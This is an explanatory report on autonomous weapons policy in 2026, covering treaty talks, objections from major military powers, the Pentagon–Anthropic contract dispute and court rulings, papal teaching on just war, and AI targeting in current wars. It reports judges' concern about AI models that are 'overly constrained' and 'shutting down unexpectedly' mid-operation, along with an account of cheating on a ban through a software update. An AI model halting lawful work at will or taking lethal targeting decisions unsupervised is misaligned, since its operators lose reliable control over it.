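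Løvold concluded after the conference that serious states must now go elsewhere. Some supporters of a treaty disagree. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, had warned in September that splitting the work between forums would deepen divisions. Germany called the CCW "the right place" for the subject, and Italy and South Korea took a similar view. Brazil thought the CCW offered the best path but said states could not postpone the goal indefinitely.

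Staying in the talks has advantages. The governments with the most advanced weapons take part, and their officers and engineers can say which limits are workable. A state that attends the 2027 sessions also gives up very little, since it can draft a treaty with others at the same time. But states may use continued talks as an excuse to put off that decision until 2028, while armies buy the weapons.

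### A treaty without the major military powers

The consensus rule lets a state block a CCW protocol even though the protocol would bind only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has 111 parties out of the convention's 128. The United States and Russia could therefore let others negotiate a protocol and then decline to join. One likely reason they block the talks anyway is that they expect a treaty to put pressure on them even if they stay out.

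A treaty could influence even states that don't join it. Members would have to follow it when they fought alongside an ally that had not joined, so the ally might have to change its plans or fight without them. Members could also refuse to make or export parts for banned weapons. Manufacturers would lose customers and might find the remaining market too small. Military lawyers in other countries could borrow the treaty's definitions, and a government that used a banned weapon would have to defend itself in public. Supporters point to the landmine treaty, which influenced some states that never signed it.

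In September, Singapore's delegate said many people would see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but objected that a premature one would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. A country facing invasion by one of those states would have an even stronger objection, because the treaty would restrict that country but not the invader.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise than landmines. A mine left in a field is evidence of who broke the rule. After a drone strike, the wreckage may look the same whether a pilot or software chose the target, and an army can switch from one to the other with a software update. Outside pressure is weak when nobody can prove a violation. Violations of a ban on weapons built to hunt people would be easier to prove than violations of detailed limits on area and duration, because campaigners could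 at least cite a manufacturer's advertising or a leaked manual.

A breakaway treaty's effect would therefore depend heavily on states such as France, Germany and Italy, which have arms industries and belong to NATO. If they joined, it would govern some advanced armies and a good part of the supply chain, but otherwise most of its members would have no such weapons to give up. All three wanted a strong mandate in October, but none has said it would leave the CCW to get one.

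The Holy See would probably join a breakaway treaty. It is a party to the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and was in the small group of states that led the cluster munitions talks, along with Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. But Leo has doubts about the practical effect of the nuclear ban, which show that he is less confident in such treaties than this record might suggest.

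## The case against a binding treaty

Only about a dozen governments oppose a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). They include the United States, Russia and Israel, which have more experience building and using such weapons than most of the treaty's supporters. The three voted together at the UN in October, but their reasons differ.

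### What the United States, Russia and Israel want

The United States objects mainly to the legal form. It largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian. It has still been willing to discuss details, and in 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain in submitting draft articles to the CCW's experts. These named weapons the law already forbids, such as any built to attack civilians, and listed precautions such as limits on targets, area and duration. Much of that overlaps with what treaty supporters want, but the articles were meant to restate existing duties and created no new ban.

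In working papers for the CCW since 2017, Russia has argued that states are discussing weapons that barely exist, that nobody can cleanly separate military from civilian robotics, and that existing law is sufficient. It accepts human control in principle but wants each state to choose the form. On the first day of the November conference, it held up business in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Later that week, its head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, and delegates in the corridors suspected that this was a tactic, according to Løvold. Russia is also fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, which gives it an obvious motive to keep its options open, though it has not offered this as a reason.

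Israel's enemies fire rockets and missiles at it, often with less than a minute's warning, and its position reflects that threat. Its diplomats have told CCW meetings that people exercise judgment when they design, test, approve and decide to use a weapon, not only when it fires. They have asked other states to consider the humanitarian advantages of autonomy in weapons. Israel also has a commercial interest, because its companies make and export such weapons.

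### Whether existing law is enough

All three governments argue that humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon, is enough. A commander who uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at military targets rather than civilians breaks that law, whether the weapon is a shell or a drone. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to check whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined that protocol, but the Pentagon carries out such reviews as a matter of policy.

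On this view, a special treaty might even do harm. If a treaty required a person to supervise a certain kind of drone, a lawyer defending an earlier attack could argue that no such duty existed at the time. Technology would also change faster than the text, which is why the United States prefers a document that states can revise easily.

Drafters can address the worry about weakening the law by adding a sentence that leaves existing duties intact. They can also put technical details in an annex, as they did in the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines, although the parties must still agree on any change. Under Article 36, each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. Such a review may stop an army from buying a reckless weapon, but it does not set a common standard for all armies.

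States have also banned particular weapons that the general law arguably covered already. Before 1995, lawyers could disagree about whether blinding lasers broke the old rule against causing unnecessary suffering. The protocol settled the question for its parties. The argument from existing law therefore shows that autonomous weapons are already subject to law, but more precise rules could still be useful. The American draft of 2023 is itself an attempt to make the law more precise.

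### Useful defences, hidden software and cheating

A badly worded ban could prohibit weapons that protect people. Ships' guns and rocket defences fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon, but the two-tier proposals allow for them. Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft in service since the 1990s, is harder to classify. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives on the source. Air forces use such weapons to destroy air defences that would otherwise shoot down their pilots.

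The ICRC's proposal would probably allow the Harpy, because a military radar is a military object, but it would limit where and for how long the aircraft could search. The Holy See's wording would ban weapons likely to cause accidental deaths, which could include the Harpy because radars usually have crews. Israel therefore has reason to worry about some proposals. But this is an argument for careful drafting, which a state can insist on if it stays in the negotiations.

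Verification is a more serious difficulty, because no army would willingly show an enemy the code that guides its weapons. Even an honest inspection would soon be out of date. A country could keep 10,000 remotely piloted drones, pass every inspection, and then install software that lets them choose their own targets when a war began. A rival that had obeyed the treaty might need months to develop and test equivalent software.

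Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's order, and give an international body a short code computed from that record. The code would reveal nothing, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If another state later alleged a violation, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the code. This would make it hard to invent a human decision afterward. The scheme would not expose an attack that the army never recorded, and a government at war might refuse to cooperate.

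Many rules of war work without inspections, including the ban on blinding lasers and the rule against shooting prisoners. Armies follow such rules partly because their own soldiers and courts expect it and partly because they want the enemy to do the same. They can also guard against cheating by studying autonomous weapons and building defences against them, since a ban on use need not cover research.

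Still, the fear of cheating is a reasonable objection when the banned weapon would give a large advantage. A small country facing a bigger neighbour might give up a laser that blinds people, but not a drone that could stop an invasion. This suggests that a narrow ban is easier to sustain than a broad one. The United States also has less reason to oppose limits that its forces already observe, because it would give up little by accepting them, even if Russia cheated.

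### Soldiers, civilians and jammed radios

Opponents of a treaty also make a moral case for autonomy in weapons. The United States did so in a 2018 working paper for the CCW, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper described munitions that could disarm themselves if they missed, software that could warn commanders of nearby civilians or estimate the effects of a blast, and automatic target recognition that could make strikes more accurate. It also made a point similar to Arkin's, that a robot can risk holding its fire.

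Most of these benefits don't require letting the machine choose whom to attack. A shell that disarms itself does not select a target, and a person can use a warning about civilians when deciding whether to approve a strike. A remotely piloted vehicle can wait to fire as long as an autonomous one can. The case for leaving the choice to the machine is narrower and depends on situations where a person would be too slow or too far away, or where there are too few people to control every weapon.

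Jamming creates many such situations. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and an enemy can block that link near the target. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link one kilometre from a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour. The drone needs 36 seconds to cover that distance, and in that time the truck moves 500 metres. Unless the drone can follow the truck by itself, it will almost certainly miss, and whatever it hits instead may be civilian.

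But a treaty doesn't have to forbid that drone, and the experts' September text does not cover it. Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling a drone through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind it, as both sides in Ukraine do. The fibre limits the drone's range and can break or tangle.

The argument is strongest when the link fails before anyone has seen the target. A country under attack may want to send drones far behind the front to look for missile launchers, through jamming that no pilot can overcome. It may also have thousands of drones and only a few hundred trained pilots. A complete ban would put that country at a serious disadvantage. The ICRC's version would still let it use autonomous drones against launchers, tanks and radars, but not against people. Even that limit would hurt an army whose enemy attacks mostly on foot. Supporters of a treaty should admit this drawback,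 since they cannot rule out that the forbidden weapon would sometimes make soldiers safer.

### What American policy requires

The United States can also cite its own rules. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

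The armed forces must therefore test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Operators need training and clear controls, and lawyers must review the weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development formally begins and again before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, such as guns that defend a crewed ship or a base under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

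The directive does not require a person to approve each target. In another CCW paper from 2018, the United States explained that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not mean manual control. A commander who judges a valley as a whole and then sends drones to find the tanks in it could therefore satisfy the directive. The directive does not ban weapons that target people either. If such a weapon passed its tests and reviews, the Pentagon could use it under its own policy, but Leo's rule on lethal decisions would forbid it.

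The policy is more detailed than anything most countries have published, and engineers must follow it now, while a treaty might take years. But the policy gives other countries no rights, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without their consent. Congress has required only that the Pentagon report any change within 30 days.

The 2023 version of the directive seems to have remained in place at least until the summer of 2026. That July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for updating the definitions, at a time when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. The policy around the directive has changed more. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the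 twelfth top-level headquarters running American military operations, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new headquarters may not weaken safeguards, but it gives the armed forces another reason to resist outside limits.

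### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also led to a dispute over who may limit the military use of AI. It instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, would not accept the clause in full.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In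 late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its products. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for products that could endanger national security, or possibly invoke a law that compels companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth then applied the label under two laws.

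The Pentagon's best argument is that authority over how the country fights belongs with elected leaders and the officers under them, because they are accountable for it and a company is not. If a supplier may decide which lawful operations its product can support, commanders cannot be sure it will work when they need it. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vital supplier creates uncertainty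 if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it was not trying to run military operations. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department and offered to help it switch suppliers. He objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds, because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. The restriction existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the contract's terms.

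This objection is weaker than the Pope's, since better software could remove it. The two causes still share some supporters. A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for it on almost every claim on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had also denied it a fair chance to respond. She thought the government's conduct did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing the company to supply Claude days before calling it a danger, and officials kept negotiating afterwards. The government also conceded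 that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a broader 2018 law covering the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the company's motives do not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Even if Anthropic has no hidden switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

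Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law targets deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On free speech, though, Lin saw the Pentagon's action as retaliation for criticism, while the majority saw it as a response to a refused contract term.

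The label under the 2018 law remains in force, and Lin has set aside the other label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

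Neither court decided whether the military may use AI to select and kill people. No American statute forbids it outright, and the United States has joined no treaty that does, so "any lawful use" can include autonomous weapons. At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority criticized the model's reliability. Katsas called it "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If those descriptions are right, they are reasons to keep the model from choosing targets as well as to doubt the supplier.

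The Pentagon has good reason to say that a company should not settle such a question. A company's terms can change with a new owner or a large enough contract, and a rival can offer the same service without them. A treaty would meet this objection because governments would write it. For a country that joined, the prohibited uses would become unlawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover them.

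### What Washington and Beijing said about human control

While its diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules, the American government announced an understanding with China on much the same subject. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen that week, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that "SI" (superintelligence), the administration's term for advanced AI, should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

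The agreement Bessent described does not appear in any written statement from the talks, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This resembles the agreement Bessent described but does not confirm a specific military promise. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

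Bessent's wording leaves much open to interpretation. Using a drone to hunt one truck is probably not a "major military action", and a person can be "involved" by approving a plan a day in advance. China's phrase may be just as flexible. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China described the weapons that concerned it as ones that nobody could stop after launch and that learned beyond human expectations, a description that would exclude almost any real weapon.

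Biden and Xi were more precise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspectors, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could quote the other's words.

A spoken understanding can still be useful. Rivals may find it easier to start with a principle than a written text, and after a summit in September the two governments had already announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. If the channel works, officers could use it to explain a drone's malfunction before the other side mistook it for an attack. But an unwritten promise is harder to verify than a treaty and easier to break. Anyone who rejects binding rules for fear that China or Russia would cheat has even more reason to expect little from a spoken understanding.

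## Whether the Pope's teaching leaves room for armed defence

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo upholds a right to self-defence, but in the same sentence he writes that the theory of just war is "now outdated". Catholics have argued since May about how those two statements fit together. His call for integral disarmament might also seem to forbid the weapons a government usually wants when it expects its rivals to break their promises.

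Integral disarmament does not require a threatened country to disarm alone, since John XXIII wanted all sides to cut their weapons at the same time. The Second Vatican Council taught in *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) that governments keep a right to lawful self-defence once peace efforts have failed, while no international authority is strong enough to prevent war. A country could hardly defend itself if it could not own weapons before an invasion began, so that right implies some permission to arm.

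The permission has limits. The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, expresses strong moral reservations about piling up weapons as a deterrent. Leo is similarly cautious about AI in paragraph 197 of the encyclical, where he asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on its development and use in war. Asking for constraints implies that he does not mean to forbid military AI entirely.

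### The conditions in the Catechism

Just war theory covers when a war may be started and how it may be fought. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, laid its Christian foundations around 400. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas gave three requirements for going to war: a ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention. For Aquinas, a cause was just if the other side deserved attack for some wrong it had done, so a ruler could fight to punish a wrong or recover stolen land, as well as to repel an invader.

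The modern Catechism is narrower. Paragraph 2309 deals only with "legitimate defense by military force", and all four of its conditions must hold at once:

- the damage the aggressor inflicts is lasting, grave and certain
- all other means of ending it have proved impractical or ineffective
- there are serious prospects of success
- the use of arms will not produce "evils and disorders graver than the evil to be eliminated"

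The paragraph adds that the power of modern weapons weighs very heavily in judging whether the last condition is met. It calls the four conditions the traditional elements of "just war" doctrine. It leaves the judgment to those responsible for the common good, which in practice means governments, so a government that wants a war also decides whether the war meets the conditions.

### Paragraph 192 and its footnote

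CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, reproduces the disputed sentence with its footnote. Leo writes that it is important "to reaffirm" that the theory, too often used to justify any kind of war, is outdated. He says this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", a legal phrase meaning the right is unchanged.

"Outdated" may be too blunt a translation. InfoVaticana's *Cope invents a quotation from Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) renders the phrase as "the overcoming of the theory". The Italian letter calling the cardinals to discuss the subject, covered in Clerical Whispers' *Synodality and Magnifica humanitas* (2026), uses the word *superamento*. Overcoming a theory in this sense can mean discarding it or moving beyond it while keeping what was sound.

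In the footnote, Leo quotes paragraph 258 of *Fratelli Tutti*, Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical. Francis complains there that every war in recent decades has been "ostensibly 'justified'". He accepts that the Catechism allows military defence, but warns that people easily stretch this to justify "preventive" attacks.

Leo ends the quotation there, just before Francis's more radical claims. Francis then asks whether modern weapons have made war's destructive power uncontrollable, and says that war's risks will probably always exceed its supposed benefits. He concludes that it is now "very difficult" to invoke the criteria of earlier centuries to speak of a possible just war. He adds in a note that Augustine's concept of just war is one "we no longer uphold in our own day".

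If war's risks always exceeded its benefits, no defender could meet the Catechism's fourth condition, and the right to self-defence could never be exercised. In practice, Francis still accepted armed defence. In September 2022, when a journalist asked him about arms for Ukraine, he said that defending one's country was legitimate and an expression of love for it. Leo's "outdated" is blunter than Francis's "very difficult", but the passage Leo quotes is mainly about misuse.

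Leo gave another reason on a flight to Madrid on 6 June. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reports him saying that the theory dates from "centuries past when we couldn't imagine the weapons" of today. That is a good argument about nuclear war but a less convincing one about a drone that destroys one truck, because a more precise weapon can make the fourth condition easier to meet. The Express Tribune's *Pope Leo says US-Israeli war against Iran not 'just war'* (2026) reports that, when asked about that war, he replied, "There is no just war there". He could have meant that this war fails the conditions, or that no war can now be called just.

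### Three readings of the sentence

Many early reports concluded that Leo had abandoned just war theory. Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares 'just war' theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026) said that he had "upended" a teaching in use since at least the fifth century. Hunter (2026), in *7 reasons to consider moving on from Just War Theory*, welcomed the change. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington takes a more careful position. He said in June that "basically no war is just" but that "there are times when military force is morally legitimate", according to Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*. He would drop the framework and the word "just" but still allow military force in some cases.

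Almost nobody claims that Leo has forbidden armed defence. A pacifist friend asked Tobias Winright, a moral theologian working in Ireland, whether the Pope had just made Catholics pacifist. Winright answered in the Jesuit magazine America (2026) that Leo had not, because he still recognises the Catechism's strict conditions for legitimate defence.

Another interpretation is that Leo rejects only the abuse of just war theory. InfoVaticana points out that he does not say that no war is just or that all armed defence is immoral. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* observes that Leo uses just war criteria himself when he analyses new technology, and names the Catholic philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser as making the same point. Paragraph 197 supports them, because Leo objects there that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", which violates the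 principle that force should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence, the Catechism's second condition. But "outdated" would be an odd word for Leo to choose if he objected only to misuse.

Others think Leo has narrowed just war theory to defence. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war* reports that Cardinal Czerny told reporters at the encyclical's launch that "one cannot talk about just war" but that a right to self-defence remains. Cardinal Víctor Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine department, takes a similar view. This reading best fits both halves of Leo's sentence. It changes less than it seems to, because the Catechism had already limited legitimate war to defence. It would matter mainly in marginal cases, such as a war to recover a province lost decades ago.

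### The case for keeping the theory

Phil Lawler, a Catholic commentator, generally admired the encyclical but was dismayed by this sentence. Lawler (2026), in *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*, concedes that Pius XII had already called war "out of date" as a way to solve international conflicts. But Pius also taught, in his 1948 Christmas message, that a people under unjust attack must not remain passive and that other nations must not simply look on. He rejected war as an instrument of policy but still accepted it as a means of defence, and he did not discard just-war theory.

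Some critics, including Word on Fire in *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory*, worry that Leo, a member of the Augustinian order, is moving away from Augustine and almost two millennia of Church history. Catholic Outlook's *The "Just War" and the Recent Popes* calls the change "maturation" rather than a rupture. History gives this view some support, since the Catechism had already dropped Aquinas's allowance for punitive wars.

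A more serious objection is that nobody can apply a right to self-defence without criteria. The Washington Stand, an American evangelical outlet, argues that just war criteria are the only internationally understood moral framework for telling Ukraine's defence from Russia's invasion. That is an overstatement, because the UN Charter also distinguishes aggression from self-defence. But the Charter has no test for whether resistance has a serious chance of success, or whether it would do more harm than surrender. Somebody has to ask those questions, whatever the Church calls them, and misuse of the criteria does not show that they are wrong.

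American officials have defended the theory too. Vice President JD Vance, a convert to Catholicism, invoked it to justify military action against Iran, and in April he suggested that the Pope "be careful" when talking about theology, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also cited the theory after Leo said that God is never on the side of those who launch bombs. Taken literally, Leo's remark would condemn the air forces that fought Nazi Germany, so the officials had a fair point about his wording. Their case on Iran is harder to make, because they would need to show that the damage from Iran was lasting, grave and certain, and that all other means had failed. Winright complains that both men mentioned the theory without attending to its principles.

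Before the encyclical appeared, the American bishops had also appealed to just war theory to answer such criticism. In the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops' Chairman on Doctrine Issues Clarification on Just War Theory*, Bishop James Massa said that the Church had taught the theory for over a thousand years and that Leo was carefully drawing on that tradition. Paragraph 192 of the encyclical made it much harder to defend the Pope this way.

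McElroy replies to the critics that the theory was meant to limit war but no longer does. He says it has become "a very elastic set of criteria" that governments can manipulate. In an earlier talk reported by the Nanovic Institute at the University of Notre Dame, he said the theory has no realistic criteria for ending a war and does not address other nations' duty to keep a conflict small. Both are real gaps, but they are reasons to add to the theory rather than drop it.

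### The cardinals' meeting of June 2026

Leo put the question to the world's cardinals at a consistory, a formal meeting of the College of Cardinals, on 26 and 27 June. Cardinal Giovanni Battista Re had written to them on 3 June. According to The Catholic Herald (2026), he asked them to reflect on how to reaffirm that the theory "is now outdated", which took the conclusion for granted. The later schedule placed the subject within a wider discussion of "the culture of power", without a session of its own.

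Fernández opened that session and said that the notion of legitimate defence needs clarifying so that people understand it "in its strictest sense", according to Kurian's *From aggression to response to aggression* (2026). He condemned pre-emptive and disproportionate warfare, and gave Israel's operations in Gaza and southern Lebanon as examples of disproportion. He also complained that Russia and the United States always seem to justify their involvement in Middle Eastern wars by "some form of supposed 'self-defence'", according to *Cardinal Fernández criticises Israel, Russia and the United States during consistory*.

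That complaint exposes a weakness in his own approach. If leaders already stretch the idea of self-defence, replacing "just war" with "legitimate defence" will not stop them. The conditions would have to be tighter, or someone other than the government at war would have to judge whether they are met.

The 178 cardinals met behind closed doors. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory With Appeal* (2026) relies on Vatican summaries, which say that "numerous groups" wanted to move beyond just war towards proportionate self-defence. McElroy also thought there was broad agreement. But the summaries left out some speeches and all of the final free discussion, so outsiders cannot tell how many cardinals objected. Cardinal Tarcisio Isao Kikuchi of Tokyo said that several participants proposed a joint statement supporting the Pope's position. They dropped the idea because not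 all the cardinals were present, and encouraged national bishops' conferences to speak instead.

Leo did not mention just war in his closing address. He praised a nonviolent response to violence that "begins by disarming oneself", which taken alone sounds close to pacifism. But according to *America*, he also said that self-defence "deserves to be further developed with the necessary theological and pastoral rigor". This suggests that he had not ruled out armed defence.

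The work has produced much comment but, it seems, no new official text. An unnamed Vatican source told Kurian that the Church might one day declare that no war is just and that only legitimate defence exists. In September, McElroy (2026), in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, saw "tremendous progress". In November, Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?*, cited The Atlantic's description of what the Church needs, a "successor theory". Until it has one, the four conditions in the Catechism remain in force.

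### An invaded country and its drones

Suppose a large country invades a small one and jams the radio links of the small country's drones. The small country's engineers offer two upgrades. With the tracking upgrade, a pilot chooses a vehicle and the drone finishes the attack alone if the signal fails. With the searching upgrade, a drone that loses its signal before a pilot has chosen a target keeps searching and attacks whatever matches its stored images of armoured vehicles.

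The country must first decide whether it may fight at all. These are the probable answers under each reading of paragraph 192. A preventive strike and a war for an ally are added to show where the readings differ.

| Reading | Fighting the invader | Striking first to prevent a possible attack | Fighting for an invaded ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo has forbidden all war | No | No | No |
| The theory is abandoned, but force is sometimes legitimate | Yes, without calling the war just | No | Unclear until new criteria exist |
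| Only its abuse is rejected | Yes, if all four conditions hold | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| It is narrowed to defence | Yes, with proportionate force | No | Probably, if defence includes defending others |

The country would have to surrender only under the pacifist reading, which hardly anyone attributes to Leo. The invasion easily meets the condition of grave damage, and if the invader refuses to negotiate, other means have failed. Whether resistance has serious prospects of success may depend on the drones. If jamming defeats most of them and an upgrade would let most get through, the upgrade could give a hopeless resistance a real chance.

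But the same reasoning would excuse poison gas if it worked well enough. The tradition therefore has separate tests for the decision to fight and the conduct of the war, so a country that is right to fight can still be wrong to use a particular weapon. The Catechism repeats the council's teaching that the outbreak of war does not make everything permissible between the warring parties.

The answer about the drones therefore depends on Leo's ban on delegating lethal decisions, whichever reading of paragraph 192 is correct. The Washington Stand also separates the two issues, rejecting his view of just war but finding him most persuasive on autonomous weapons.

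The tracking upgrade is probably acceptable under his rule, because a person has chosen the vehicle and decided to attack it. The time between losing the signal and hitting the target should be short, because without a signal the pilot can't turn the drone away if an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle. The searching upgrade breaks the rule, because no person decides to attack the particular crew it kills.

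The ban would prevent some of the country's attacks. Suppose that out of every 100 drones, 40 lose their signal after a pilot has chosen a target and 20 lose it before. Leo's rule would let the 40 complete their attacks, but not the 20. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argued that in a "supreme emergency", a community facing catastrophe may break even the rules that protect the innocent. The country's government might appeal to this argument if it were close to defeat. Leo makes no such exception, and Catholic teaching generally denies that a good end can excuse a wrong act.

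The defender also has a practical reason for caution, because it is fighting on its own territory. If a drone searching for targets mistakes a tractor or a bus for an armoured vehicle, the people inside will probably be the defender's own citizens.

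## What AI does in current wars, and what human control amounts to

In November Leo described decisions about life and death as "increasingly entrusted to machines", a factual claim that can be tested against evidence. The best recent evidence comes from the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Useful evidence also comes from Gaza and Ukraine, but very little comes from Sudan. Armies keep most of their records secret, so much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials.

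The table sets out the main uses of AI that affect who is attacked.

| Use | What the machine does | What a person still decides | Time the person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target lists | Searches images, signals and records, then proposes and ranks targets | Whether to attack each target, and with what | Unpublished for Iran; about 20 seconds in a disputed account of Gaza |
| Drones that home in by themselves | Follows a chosen object and steers the last stretch | Which object to attack, and when | As long as the video link lasts; often none after that |
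| Planning with language models | Answers questions, summarises reports and suggests options | Which option to take, and whether to check the sources | No published figure |

All three leave a person formally in control. Whether that person exercises control in practice depends on the time available, the information on the screen and the orders from superiors.

### Target lists in the Iran war

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and intelligence reports, and proposes targets. According to Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?*, each target's coordinates, sources, risk assessments and legal approvals then move through a digital pipeline, while another program suggests a weapon. Officers can question the system in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude. The New York Times (2026)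 reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and after three weeks they were striking 300 to 500 a day. A thousand a day is about one every 90 seconds, but officers may have had longer to consider each target. If twenty teams worked in parallel, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war.

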